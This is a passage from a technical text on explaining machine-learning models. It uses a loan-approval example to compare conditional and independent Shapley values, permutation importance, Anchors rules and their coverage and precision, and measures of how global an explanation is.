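The original loan example avoids the problem because income and debt are independent and every combination occurs. Suppose instead that half of the applicants in the training data have both a low income and high debt, and half have neither. The bank's model uses only income and rejects anyone whose income is low. Our applicant has a low income and high debt, so the model rejects her.

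Independent filling-in draws the hidden value from all applicants, whatever the known features are. Conditional filling-in draws it only from applicants who share the known values. This gives the following probabilities of rejection:

| What we know about her | Independent filling-in | Conditional filling-in |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| low income | 1 | 1 |
| high debt | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

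Only the third row differs. If we know only her debt, independent filling-in gives her a low income half the time, so the probability of rejection is 1/2. Conditional filling-in always gives her a low income, because everyone with high debt has a low income.

The Shapley values are again averages over the two possible orders. With independent filling-in, income adds 1/2 whether it comes first or second, and debt never adds anything, so the scores are 1/2 for income and 0 for debt. With conditional filling-in, whichever feature comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets (1/2 + 0)/2 = 1/4.

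The first pair of scores matches what the model does. But when one feature is hidden, half of the filled-in applicants have either a low income with ordinary debt or an ordinary income with high debt, and the bank has never had such an applicant. The second pair avoids these applicants but gives half of the importance to a feature the model ignores.

The two kinds of filling-in are easy to mix up. Robnik-Šikonja defines the prediction without a feature as the expected prediction given the remaining features, which is conditional. But his formula for approximating this in EXPLAIN weights each replacement value by how common it is overall, which is independent. For this applicant, income scores 1/2 under the formula but 0 under the definition, because her income can already be inferred from her debt.

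### Scores that are true to the model

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither kind of filling-in is right in every case. They call independent filling-in true to the model and conditional filling-in true to the data.

The argument for independent filling-in depends on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Observing that someone has high debt tells us that her income is probably low, but typing a higher debt into the bank's form doesn't change the income on the form. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, credit this argument to Janzing and colleagues, who hold that a feature's score should capture the effect of setting it. Conditional filling-in instead measures what we learn from observing the feature.

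This matters to the applicant if she wants to know what to change. Suppose she finds a better job and applies again with the same debt. No one like her occurs in the training data now, but the model will approve her, as the independent scores implied. The conditional scores would have given her equal reason to pay off her debt, which would not have changed the decision. So the unrealistic case may be the one she is asking about. Conditional scores would also be a risky basis for a refusal letter under US credit law, since they can assign importance to a factor the lender never considered.

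Chen and colleagues tested this on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when the ranking came from independent filling-in. That is what one would expect, since for a linear model the independent score has a simple form:

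score of feature i = weight of i × (value of i − average value of i)

The model's output also falls by this amount when feature i is set to its average, so the test measures nearly the same thing as the score. The test confirms that these scores describe the model, but it doesn't show that real applicants could change one feature to its average without changing the others.

Another of their examples shows that conditional scores can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health survey data on about 25,500 people. Body mass index (BMI) was in the survey but not in the model. When they included it among the features to explain, conditional filling-in gave it credit because BMI is correlated with features the model does use, and the scores of the other features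 shrank. Someone could therefore change the explanation of a fixed model just by adding features to the list.

Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional scores could be useful when a lender removes a sensitive feature such as sex from its model but other features still carry much of the same information. A conditional score for the removed feature could reveal this overlap, though they admit that a simple correlation check would too.

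### Scores that are true to the data

Four simple models fit the bank's records perfectly when low income and high debt always occur together. They differ only in their predictions for the two kinds of applicant who never occur. With independent filling-in, those predictions determine our applicant's scores:

| The model rejects people with | Low income, ordinary debt | Ordinary income, high debt | Score for income | Score for debt |
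|---|---|---|---|---|
| low income | reject | approve | 1/2 | 0 |
| high debt | approve | reject | 0 | 1/2 |
| either | reject | reject | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| both | approve | approve | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The first two models make the same decision about every applicant on record but have opposite explanations. Conditional filling-in gives each feature 1/4 under all four models.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make this argument in general form in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The data manifold is the region of feature combinations where real cases lie. Two models that agree everywhere there always get the same conditional scores, but they can get very different independent ones. In one experiment, two neural networks predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. Training discouraged the second network from relying on sex. The two networks agreed on 98.5%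 of the data, and conditional filling-in gave them similar explanations. Independent filling-in gave sex a score of zero in the second network, which looks reassuring even though its decisions barely differed from the first network's.

One defence of independent filling-in is that the models in the table really are different, and that the difference will matter as soon as someone with a low income and ordinary debt applies. I think this defence works for models as simple as these, where someone chose a rule that extends predictably to new cases. It is weaker for a large neural network, whose behaviour far from its training data may not follow any recognisable rule.

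Frye and colleagues also show what goes wrong when the model's task is to spot unusual cases. They generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each. In an ordinary case, all 20 values were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five values were close to one of these numbers and the remaining 15 were close to the other. A detector learned to identify the outliers without error. When it flags an outlier, the first five features should get the five highest scores, because the case is unusual only in that they differ from the other 15.

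With independent filling-in, a quarter of the explanations failed this test when the data had very little noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. The error rate was far lower with conditional filling-in. Independent filling-in often combines values from a case near 0 with values from a case near 1. The result is itself an outlier, so the detector flags cases that the explanation method created. This task favours conditional filling-in because the correct answer is a broken correlation, but a bank that wanted to explain a novelty warning would face the same task.

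Conditional scores measure how much information each feature carries about the outcome, at least when the model is very good. Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people had taken LSD, using ten yes/no features that were mostly about the use of other drugs. They then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages agreed with the original model's conditional scores. As with ROAR, this finding is mostly about the data.

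Sometimes people want to learn about the data rather than the model. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that keeps a few features and drops the rest. When several genes carry the same information, a Lasso may keep the wrong one, and independent filling-in gives no credit to the genes the Lasso dropped. Conditional filling-in shares the credit among genes that carry the same information, and it found more of the 40 genes no matter how many of the top-ranked genes were counted.

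They got similar results by keeping independent filling-in and switching to an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting it took seconds, whereas conditional filling-in had taken six hours on a laptop. So a biologist who wants importance spread across correlated genes may do better to change the model than the explanation method.

### Permuting a feature across the whole data set

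The same problem affects scores for a whole model. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among all cases and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. In the loan example with perfectly paired features, shuffling the incomes gives half of the applicants an income that doesn't fit their debt, and the model's accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. All of its mistakes are on applicants who couldn't have come from the training data.

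Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, examined what flexible models do with such cases. (This is the statistician Giles Hooker, not the Hooker who led the work on ROAR.) They simulated an outcome equal to one feature plus noise. A second feature was strongly correlated with the first but had no effect on the outcome. They then trained 100 random forests, each of which averages many decision trees, and 100 small neural networks.

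When the first feature is high and the second is low, a good model should follow the first, but the forests didn't do so reliably. Each tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same branch, and where no training cases are nearby, either feature may determine the branch. The forests' predictions therefore shifted with the second feature, and permutation importance assigned it an effect it didn't have. The neural networks' predictions varied much more from one network to the next away from the data than near it, and shuffling made this variation look like importance.

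Hooker, Mentch and Zhou recommend four alternatives:

- Draw new values for the feature from those that fit the other features, and keep the model.
- Remove the feature and train a new model.
- Shuffle the feature and train a new model.
- Draw new values that fit the other features and train a new model.

They compared these on ten simulated data sets of 200 cases each, in which two of the features had a correlation of 0.9. Apart from random variation, the four alternatives ranked the features in the same order for forests, neural networks and linear models.

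The agreement has a cost, because all four give correlated features less importance. For a linear model, the average increase in squared error per case is

- with ordinary shuffling: 2 × weight² × variance of the feature
- with values that fit the other features: 2 × weight² × variance that remains once the other features are known

If two features follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9, only 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the variance in one remains once the other is known, so the second score is 19% of the first. In the paired loan data, no variance remains, so all four alternatives would give the applicants' income an importance of zero, although it is the only feature the model uses. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou consider it most reliable to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and retrain. That would show that income and debt jointly matter, but not which of them the bank's model uses.

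The choice also affected their results on real data, where they predicted the hourly number of bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest after shuffling. Someone who used ordinary shuffling to pick features might have kept temperature and left out the year. Nobody knows the correct ranking here, so the example doesn't show which score is right.

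### Discarding the unrealistic cases

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It fills in values independently, then discards any filled-in case that falls outside a chosen region Z where the data are common:

v(S) = average prediction over the filled-in cases that lie inside Z

A second model, trained to detect unfamiliar cases, can classify cases as inside or outside Z. The scores therefore depend on how well that model measures novelty.

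For the paired loan data, this gives the same result as conditional filling-in. The only realistic applicants with high debt have a low income, so income and debt get 1/4 each. The two methods differ when the unusual combinations are rare rather than absent. Suppose 5% of applicants have a low income and ordinary debt, another 5% have an ordinary income and high debt, and the rest are split evenly between the two common groups. The model still uses income alone.

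| Method | Score for income | Score for debt |
|---|---|---|
| independent filling-in | 0.50 | 0 |
| conditional filling-in | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| ManifoldShap, rare groups inside Z | 0.50 | 0 |
| ManifoldShap, rare groups outside Z | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The scores depend on whether a 5% group counts as realistic. Taufiq and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a larger region brings the scores closer to the independent ones but protects them less against odd behaviour where data are scarce.

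A test of the trade-off used 500 artificial cases with two features that had a correlation of 0.85. The outcome equalled feature 1, so feature 2 had no effect. Independent filling-in always ranked feature 1 first. ManifoldShap wrongly ranked feature 2 first in 4% of cases, and conditional filling-in did so in more than 30%.

The last figure is surprisingly high, but we can check it. When we know only feature 2, our best estimate of feature 1 is 0.85 × feature 2, so the conditional scores are

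score of feature 2 = 0.85 × feature 2 / 2

score of feature 1 = feature 1 − 0.85 × feature 2 / 2

If feature 1 is 0.5 and feature 2 is 1, feature 1 gets a score of 0.075 and feature 2, which the model ignores, gets 0.425. Feature 2 gets the larger score in magnitude whenever feature 1 lies between 0 and 0.85 × feature 2. If the features follow bell curves with this correlation, that happens about 32% of the time.

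Taufiq and colleagues then changed the model's behaviour only outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. Independent filling-in now ranked feature 2 first in more than half of the cases, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap. These comparisons treat the independent scores of the original model as the truth, so someone who wants scores that are true to the data would not consider them fair. The result still matters to anyone who relies on explanations to audit a model, because Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that explanations that rely on unrealistic inputs can be manipulated.

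### Learning which values belong together

Conditional filling-in is simple with two yes/no features but harder with detailed records. The bank may have no record of anyone else with exactly the applicant's income, age and job title, and so no realistic debt to copy. It also needs a different set of realistic values for every combination of known features.

Frye and colleagues offer two ways to avoid unrealistic inputs. One is to train a generative model, which learns the patterns in the data and can fill in hidden values plausibly. The other is to train a model to estimate v(S) directly from incomplete inputs. The direct approach is more stable and performs better, but the generative model is more flexible because it produces complete cases that people can inspect. Taufiq and colleagues object that learning v(S) directly is even harder than training the original model. Other researchers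 have used generative models to make LIME's altered inputs more realistic.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that extrapolation errors affect all non-trivial measures of variable importance. They report that their remedies reduce or eliminate extrapolation. One uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features that preserve the correlations in the data. Another restricts a type of plot that tracks how a model responds to small changes in a feature. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses the older distinction, comparing both kinds of Shapley value on four prediction tasks from US census data.

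Better generative models would make conditional filling-in more accurate, but they can't settle whether debt should get credit in a model that ignores it. They are also likely to be least reliable for unusual applicants, who need the most care. Nobody in the data resembles the applicant who earns €30,000 and owes €90,000, so the data contain no realistic age or job title to fill in for her. The generative model has to extrapolate too, and the values it fills in will look as plausible as any others.

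## How many instances an explanation covers

The word "representativeness" has at least three meanings in work on explanations. It can mean how many instances a method provides an explanation for, which is the meaning Dembinsky and colleagues adopted for VXAI. It can also mean how many instances a single explanation is true of. When an explanation consists of examples, it can mean how typical they are. For instance, an applicant whose debt was fifty times the next highest on record would be an unrepresentative example of the people a bank rejects.

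Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, treat representativeness as another name for completeness. They count an explanation as complete if it covers all the components an AI uses for its recommendations, or if it helps people understand many recommendations. An explanation can meet one criterion without the other. For example, the rule "if income is low, the model rejects" could help people understand the decisions for half of all applicants even though it leaves out debt. A full attribution for one applicant includes every feature, but it only helps people understand the decision about her.

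For rules, coverage and precision give an exact measure of how many instances an explanation is true of.

### Coverage and precision

*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defines an explanation's coverage as how often people think they can use it to predict the model's behaviour, and its precision as how accurate those predictions are. For a rule, coverage is the share of instances that satisfy its conditions, and precision is the share of those instances for which the model makes the prediction the rule states.

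These are the values for the original loan model, which rejects anyone with a low income or high debt:

| Rule | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| reject (no conditions) | 1 | 3/4 |
| if income is low, reject | 1/2 | 1 |
| if income is low and debt is high, reject | 1/4 | 1 |
| if income is not low, reject | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Neither coverage nor precision is enough by itself. The rule with no conditions covers everyone but is wrong about one applicant in four. Adding "income is low" fixes this but halves the coverage. Adding "debt is high" as well halves the coverage again without improving precision. A new condition can never increase coverage, and it can lower precision, as the last row shows.

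Attributions don't specify which other cases they apply to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives an example from a model that rates sentences as positive or negative. In one sentence, LIME gave the word "not" a positive influence. A reader might wrongly expect "not" to have the same influence in another sentence. A rule such as "if 'not' and 'bad' both appear, the model predicts positive" makes this mistake less likely, because anyone can check whether both words are there.

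### How Anchors builds a rule

Anchors looks for a rule about one instance that has high precision and, among such rules, the widest coverage. For the applicant with a low income and high debt, who is also under 30, it works as follows:

1. It starts with a rule that has no conditions.
2. It forms candidate rules by adding one of her own conditions: "income is low", "debt is high" or "age is under 30".
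3. It estimates each candidate's precision by generating altered applicants who satisfy the candidate's conditions and running the model on them.
4. It keeps the most precise candidates, up to ten in the published experiments.
5. If any candidate's precision is reliably above a target, usually 0.95, it stores the one with the widest coverage.
6. It extends the remaining candidates by one more condition and repeats the process. It discards any rule that doesn't cover more than the best one it has stored, and stops when none are left.

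In her case, the search ends after one round. "Income is low" and "debt is high" both have a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/2, and any longer rule would cover fewer applicants. Anchors returns one of the two, and the applicant cannot tell that the other was equally good. LENS, the method of Watson and colleagues, would return both. When the search takes several rounds, coverage falls and precision usually rises. *MAnchors* (2025), which proposes a faster version of Anchors, describes this as a gradual change from a general explanation to one specific to the input.

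The third step takes the most computation, because every altered applicant requires another run of the model. Anchors needs fewer runs because it uses an algorithm called KL-LUCB, which treats the candidates like slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm repeatedly samples the candidate with the best average so far and another that could still turn out to be better, so it uses few runs on weak candidates. It stops when the second candidate can no longer be better than the first by more than a small tolerance.

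The precision guarantee has the form

P(precision of the rule ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

where τ is the target and δ is the accepted risk of error, 0.05 in the experiments. For a sense of scale, suppose a rule's precision were exactly 0.95. The chance that 59 altered applicants in a row would all get the stated prediction is 0.95⁵⁹, or slightly under 5%. A run of 59 agreements is therefore fairly good evidence that a rule's precision is above 0.95, at least if this is the only rule under test.

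The guarantee still allows a rule to fail in one of every twenty cases it covers, so two rules with opposite predictions can cover the same applicant. It also applies to the altered applicants, who may not resemble real ones. Coverage has no similar guarantee, because the search can miss a rule that covers more applicants.

Anchors always finds a rule, because one that includes every feature of the instance will be precise enough. Such a rule may cover almost nobody. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example for a man whose probability of earning more than $50,000 was 0.57, close to the point where the prediction would change. The rule needed nine conditions, including his country, race, age range, education and occupation. Its length shows that the prediction was borderline, but not much else about the model.

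### What people could predict

Ribeiro and colleagues first simulated users who applied each rule exactly as written. Across three data sets and three types of model, average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%, as intended. Average coverage ranged from 28.6% for a loan model down to 1.1% for a neural network that predicted whether former prisoners would be rearrested. So even a rule chosen for its coverage often applied to very few people. (Well-chosen sets of rules can cover far more.)

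They then ran a study with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Participants saw a model's predictions on some cases and then predicted its output on new ones. They could answer "I don't know" and were told to make a prediction only when very confident. Two tasks used tables of personal data, and the other two used a model that answers questions about a picture. The table shows how often participants made a prediction and, after the slash, how often those predictions were right.

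| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | 79.6% / 54.8% | 89.2% / 68.3% | 43.1% / 100% |
| rearrest | 63.5% / 83.1% | 55.4% / 98.1% | 24.6% / 97.8% |
| first picture | 39.8% / 61.5% | 71.5% / 57.5% | 31.9% / 93.0% |
| second picture | 30.8% / 68.4% | 54.2% / 76.3% | 27.3% / 98.9% |

Participants with an anchor knew when not to make a prediction. They were also faster, taking 13 seconds per prediction on the income task compared with 28.5 seconds for LIME. Of the 26 participants, 21 preferred anchors.

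But multiplying the two percentages gives a rough estimate of the share of all cases people got right, and LIME did better on this measure in every task. On the income task, people got about 61% of cases right with LIME and 43% with an anchor. They also got about 28% wrong with LIME, but none with an anchor. Which explanation is better therefore depends on how much worse a confident mistake is than an "I don't know". An anchor is probably better for a loan officer who can pass unclear cases to a colleague.

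With a second anchor, people made predictions on 62.3% of income cases, up from 43.1%, and on 45.4% of rearrest cases, up from 24.6%. Their precision on the income task fell to 87.4%, slightly below the 89.9% for people with two LIME explanations. The paper doesn't establish why precision fell, but two rules are harder to apply correctly than one.

### Boxes instead of fixed values

Anchors cover so few instances partly because the method handles numeric features crudely. Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretable Regional Descriptors* that Anchors either lets a feature take any value or fixes it at the instance's value. Dividing a feature into ranges beforehand helps, but the search can't adjust those ranges.

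Their alternative describes a box around the instance, with a range for each number and a set of allowed values for each category. The aim is to find the largest box in which every prediction stays close enough to the original one. In their example, a 22-year-old woman applies for a loan of €4,000 to buy a car. The model rates her as a moderate risk, and the bank rejects her. The table shows some of the values that would have left her in the same risk class:

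| Feature | Her value | If all features may change together | If only this feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| age | 22 | 19 to 22 | 19 to 75 |
| housing | rent | rent | any |
| loan amount | €4,000 | €4,000 to €5,389 | €2,127 to €8,424 |
| savings | little | any | any |

The bank could use the box to tell her that she would still be a moderate risk even with moderate savings and a highly skilled job. The last column can mislead because changes that each leave the result the same may not do so together. For instance, the column doesn't establish the result for a 60-year-old homeowner who wants €8,000. The box is much narrower because its result has to hold for every combination inside it.

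Dandl and colleagues prove that in the largest possible box, a feature the model ignores gets its full range. They also prove that if all predictions in the box agree, a feature that matters locally gets less than its full range. The widths of the ranges in an ideal box, which meets both conditions, therefore indicate which features mattered. In practice, a method can check only a finite number of points, and finding the largest box is a very hard search problem. Some methods start with a large box and shrink it until the predictions agree, while others start from the instance and expand.

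### Where a surrogate can be trusted

The same idea can be used to set limits on where an attribution applies. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, look for a box in which a simple surrogate stays within a chosen error of the real model. Suppose a model's estimate of default risk rises by 0.1 for every €10,000 of debt until it reaches 0.6 at €60,000, and then stays there. A surrogate fitted to an applicant with €40,000 of debt would capture only the rising part. With a tolerance of 0.05, it would be accurate for debts up to €65,000. The bank could then give the applicant this limit along with the explanation, so that nobody applies the explanation to a person who owes €100,000.

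The method requires the surrogate to be accurate in at least 99% of the box's volume, with 99% confidence. To check a box, the method draws random points from it, at least 459 for these settings, and accepts the box only if the surrogate is close enough at every point. If the surrogate fails at any point, the method adds that point to its list of known failures and looks for a different box.

Finding the largest box would take too long. Havasi and colleagues prove that the number of model runs in the worst case grows roughly like the number of ways to choose half of the features. There are 252 ways for 10 features and about 155 million for 30. Their method finds a range for each feature separately, uses these ranges to limit the search over small groups of features, and merges the groups step by step. The result may not be the largest box, but they report that the method finds significantly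 larger regions than earlier methods did.

The boxes can also show that a surrogate is misleading. If the surrogate gives debt no weight but stops matching the model as soon as debt changes, the box will be very narrow along the debt dimension.

### Widening an explanation with proof

Random checks can miss rare exceptions to an explanation. Abductive explanations, which Marques-Silva and Huang used to argue against Shapley values, have no exceptions, but they can cover very few instances when features are numbers. For example, the explanation "income is €30,000 and debt is €90,000" guarantees a rejection only for people with exactly those figures.

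Rocha Filho, da Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, describe a 2023 method by Izza and colleagues that "inflates" such explanations. The method raises a feature's upper limit by a small step and uses a solver to prove that every input within the new limits gets the same prediction. It repeats this until the proof fails, then goes back one step. It then lowers the feature's lower limit in the same way and moves on to the other features.

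Suppose a bank rejects anyone who owes more than they earn, and that both figures can range from 0 to €100,000. For an applicant who earns €30,000 and owes €90,000, the order in which we widen the two features makes a big difference:

| Method | Income | Debt | Share of all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| widen income first | below €90,000 | €90,000 or more | 9% |
| widen debt first | €30,000 or less | above €30,000 | 21% |
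| stop income at €50,000, then widen debt | €50,000 or less | above €50,000 | 25% |

All three boxes guarantee a rejection. The last is the most general explanation of this type, because no larger box contains the applicant and guarantees a rejection. The result also depends on the step size. Lowering the debt limit from €90,000 in steps of €1,000 takes 60 proofs. Steps of €25,000 take only three, but the limit stops at €40,000, though it could have gone almost to €30,000.

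Rocha Filho and colleagues propose two improvements. Onestep uses optimisation to calculate each limit directly, which removes the problem of step size. Twostep also restricts how far some features can expand at first, so that they don't use up the room that others need. They compared the two on 12 data sets, using small neural networks and support vector machines that separate classes with a flat boundary. Twostep's explanations covered up to 72.60% more instances on average, and computing them took 55.65% longer.

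These gains are relative, so an explanation that covered 1% of instances would cover about 1.7% after a gain of 72.60%. They are measured against Onestep, not the method of Izza and colleagues, though the paper argues that Onestep already improves on that method.

### Explanations that recur across images

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses concepts such as "harbour" and "forest" to explain predictions about images, because ranges of pixel values would mean little to a reader. The method looks for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve a prediction when all other concepts in its vocabulary are erased from the network's internal representation of the image. For one picture of a ship, "harbour" alone was enough. For a picture of a deer, "forest" was enough, which suggests that the model was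 relying on the background.

They then count how often each explanation occurs in a set of images on which the model behaves the same way, such as correctly classified ships. In tests on three classifiers and two image collections, a few short explanations covered a large majority of the images in a set. The explanations also applied to new images on which the model behaved the same way. This is encouraging because it means explanations of single images can be fairly representative even if nobody designed them to be.

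However, these counts differ from the coverage of a rule, because they leave out images on which the model behaves differently. In the loan example, "income is low" covers half of all applicants but explains two-thirds of the rejected ones. The counts don't measure precision either. "Forest" might explain most of the deer a model recognises, even if the model labels many other forest pictures differently. An instance can also have several explanations. "Debt is high" also explains two-thirds of the rejections, so the two shares add up to more than 1.

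### A score for how global a method is

*Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport* (Hill, Bone and colleagues, 2025) introduces Wasserstein Globalness, a measure that works for attributions as well as for selected features. It measures how similar a method's explanations are across a data set, rather than how many instances each explanation is true of. Scores range from 0, when the explanations are spread evenly over all the possibilities, to 1, when every instance gets the same explanation.

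The calculation uses optimal transport to compare the method's explanations with an even spread. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least work, as if they were piles of sand. The work depends on how much sand moves and how far.

Suppose a method picks a smallest set of features that guarantees each loan applicant's prediction. The two low-income groups get "income", the group with high debt but not a low income gets "debt", the approved group gets "both", and no group gets "neither".

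| | neither | income | debt | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the method's explanations | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| even spread | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Let the distance between two explanations be the number of features on which they differ. The cheapest way to reach an even spread is to move 1/4 from "income" to "neither", a distance of 1, which costs 1/4. If everyone got "both", the cost would be 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 1. Dividing the first cost by the second gives a globalness of 0.25. (Hill and colleagues square the distances in their experiments, which changes the numbers but not the idea.)

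They argue that any measure of globalness should satisfy six axioms, and prove that theirs does:

- The score is never negative.
- Small changes in the distribution of explanations produce only small changes in the score.
- A mixture of two sets of explanations never scores higher than the weighted average of their separate scores.
- The score is 0 only for an even spread.
- It is highest when every instance gets the same explanation.
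- Changes that preserve the distances between explanations leave it the same, but other changes can affect it.

The last axiom rules out some familiar measures of diversity. In one of the paper's examples, each explanation is a single number. Reversing all the signs or adding 12 to every number leaves globalness at 0.43. Removing the minus signs brings the explanations closer together, and globalness rises to 0.60. Entropy, a standard measure of spread, stays at 2.09 in every case because it ignores distance.

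Globalness and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose we give applicants with low income and high debt the explanation "both" instead of "income". Globalness rises from 0.25 to 0.5 because more people share an explanation with the approved group. But the rule behind these applicants' explanation covers a quarter of all applicants instead of half.

A high score also doesn't show that the explanations are right, since a method that gave "income" as the explanation for everyone would score 1. Hill and colleagues therefore suggest using globalness to choose between methods that reflect the model about equally well. On handwritten digits, for example, four methods scored between 98.1 and 98.2 on a version of the insertion test. Of these, Hill and colleagues would prefer a version of SmoothGrad because its explanations were the most global.

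Another test compared explanation methods on artificial data with two clusters, where a different feature determined the class in each. The correct explanations had low globalness, although each was true of a whole cluster. Integrated Gradients came closest to the correct globalness and was also the most accurate. SAGE, which gives the same explanation for every instance, could not represent both clusters.

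### What to count over

Coverage is the share of cases an explanation applies to, and methods differ on which cases they count. The obvious choice is the training data or other past cases, though people who want to use an explanation usually care more about future cases. Methods that use boxes, which set a range of values for each feature, often measure coverage by volume, which treats every possible combination of values as equally likely.

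Suppose low income means less than €25,000 and high debt means more than €40,000. Recorded incomes range from €0 to €500,000, and debts from €0 to €200,000. The bank plans to use the same model at a new branch in a poorer town, where 80% of applicants will have a low income and half will have high debt, independently of income.

| | Past applicants | New branch | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| coverage of "if income is low, reject" | 50% | 80% | 5% |
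| coverage of "if debt is high, reject" | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| coverage of the rule with both conditions | 25% | 40% | 4% |
| precision of rejecting everyone | 75% | 90% | 81% |

The short rules cover equal numbers of past applicants. At the new branch, the income rule covers more people than the debt rule, but the debt rule covers 16 times as much volume. A search for the widest rule could therefore give the same applicant a different reason depending on which of these measures it uses.

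Volume has the advantage of not depending on who happened to apply. Dandl and colleagues suggest generating evenly spread cases because they want their boxes to be faithful to the model rather than to the process that produced the data. Real cases can also be too scarce to test a narrow explanation. A rule that covers 1% of 500 records covers five people. Even if the model gives all five the stated prediction, the rule's precision could be as low as 55%, since a rule with that precision would pass about one time in twenty. For a similar reason, Rocha Filho and colleagues measured coverage on both the original data and synthetic data.

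But most of the volume may contain nobody. If each category counts as an equal share, the box for the woman who wanted to buy a car contains about 1/15,500 of the possible inputs. It could contain a much larger share of the bank's customers if most of them are young and want small loans.

Volume also depends on the range of the bank's data and the scale used to record it. If a new applicant owes €10 million, fifty times the previous maximum, the range of debts expands and the debt rule's coverage rises from 80% to 99.6%. If incomes start at €1,000 and the bank records them on a logarithmic scale, low incomes take up about 52% of the range instead of 5%. *Identifying the Most Explainable Classifier* (Mullins, 2019) measures coverage by the radius of the largest ball that contains a given point, not necessarily at its centre, and in which the prediction stays the same. Even recording amounts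 in cents instead of euros changes this radius. Coverage is also infinite for a model with two classes and a flat boundary between them, however few real cases lie on one side.

A rule's precision also depends on whether it is measured on recorded or altered cases. In the earlier example, low income and high debt always occurred together and the model used only income. The rule "if debt is high, reject" was true of every applicant on record, so its precision there was 1. For tabular data, Anchors instead tests a rule by keeping its features fixed and copying the rest from another case. Half of the altered applicants would have high debt and an ordinary income, and the model would accept them, so the precision would fall to 1/2. As with Shapley values, the first score is true to the data and the second is true to the model.

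For text, the gap between the definition of coverage and what the software does can be larger than it looks. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, analyse the default version of Anchors, which replaces each word outside the rule with a placeholder half of the time. They explain a positive rating of a restaurant review with the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". This rule has a precision of 0.97, and 12% of the reviews in the collection contain all four words. If coverage instead meant the share of altered copies that keep the words, it would be (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, for any four-word rule, however common its words are. Maximising coverage under this sampling is therefore the same as finding the shortest rule, as *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) notes, and the default software simply looks for the shortest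 rule.

Generated cases can even produce rules that cover no real cases. Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, tested two methods that explain a prediction with a decision tree trained on generated cases, and found "phantom branches" that contained no real data. Their own method relies mainly on dense clusters of real cases, and they report that it is more representative than three established alternatives.

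The right choice depends on what the person asking wants to know. An engineer who wants to know how a model behaves on unusual inputs may want to count by volume, or at least include cases that nobody has recorded. A regulator who wants to know how many people a rule affects needs to count real applicants. Nobody can count future applicants in advance, so the best substitute is usually a set of recent applications that weren't used to find the rule. At the new branch, even a set like this would put the income rule's coverage at 50% when the true figure was 80%.

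## Explaining one prediction, a group or the whole model

A bank can get a global explanation of its model either by describing the model directly or by explaining many predictions one at a time and combining the results.

### Describing the model directly

Some models are simple enough to read. If a bank computes risk as 3 × income shortfall + 1 × debt, the two weights describe every prediction.

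If a model's weights aren't readable, the bank can train a surrogate. Suppose a surrogate for the loan model uses only whether income is low. It matches the model on the low-income half of applicants, all of whom the model rejects. It has to give all other applicants a single answer, although the model rejects half of them. Its fidelity is therefore 3/4, the same as that of a surrogate that rejects everyone.

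A third option is a curve that shows the average effect of one feature. The best-known type is the partial dependence plot, which Britton (2019), in *VINE*, describes as the best guess at a prediction when we know only one feature's value. To draw it, we give every case the same value of the feature, leave the other features alone, and average the model's predictions:

average effect at value v = (1/N) × sum over all N cases of the prediction with the feature set to v

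In the original loan model, the average probability of rejection is 1 if everyone has a low income and 1/2 if nobody does. The curve therefore shows a drop of 1/2 in the risk of rejection when income is higher, but no applicant's risk changes by that amount. Income makes no difference for people with high debt and decides the outcome for everyone else.

A feature's average curve can be flat even when the feature matters a great deal. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) simulated 500 cases in which the outcome rose by 3 for each unit of feature 1 if feature 3 was positive, and fell by 3 otherwise. A neural network accounted for 94% of the variation in new cases, but its average curve for feature 1 was nearly flat because the two effects cancelled out.

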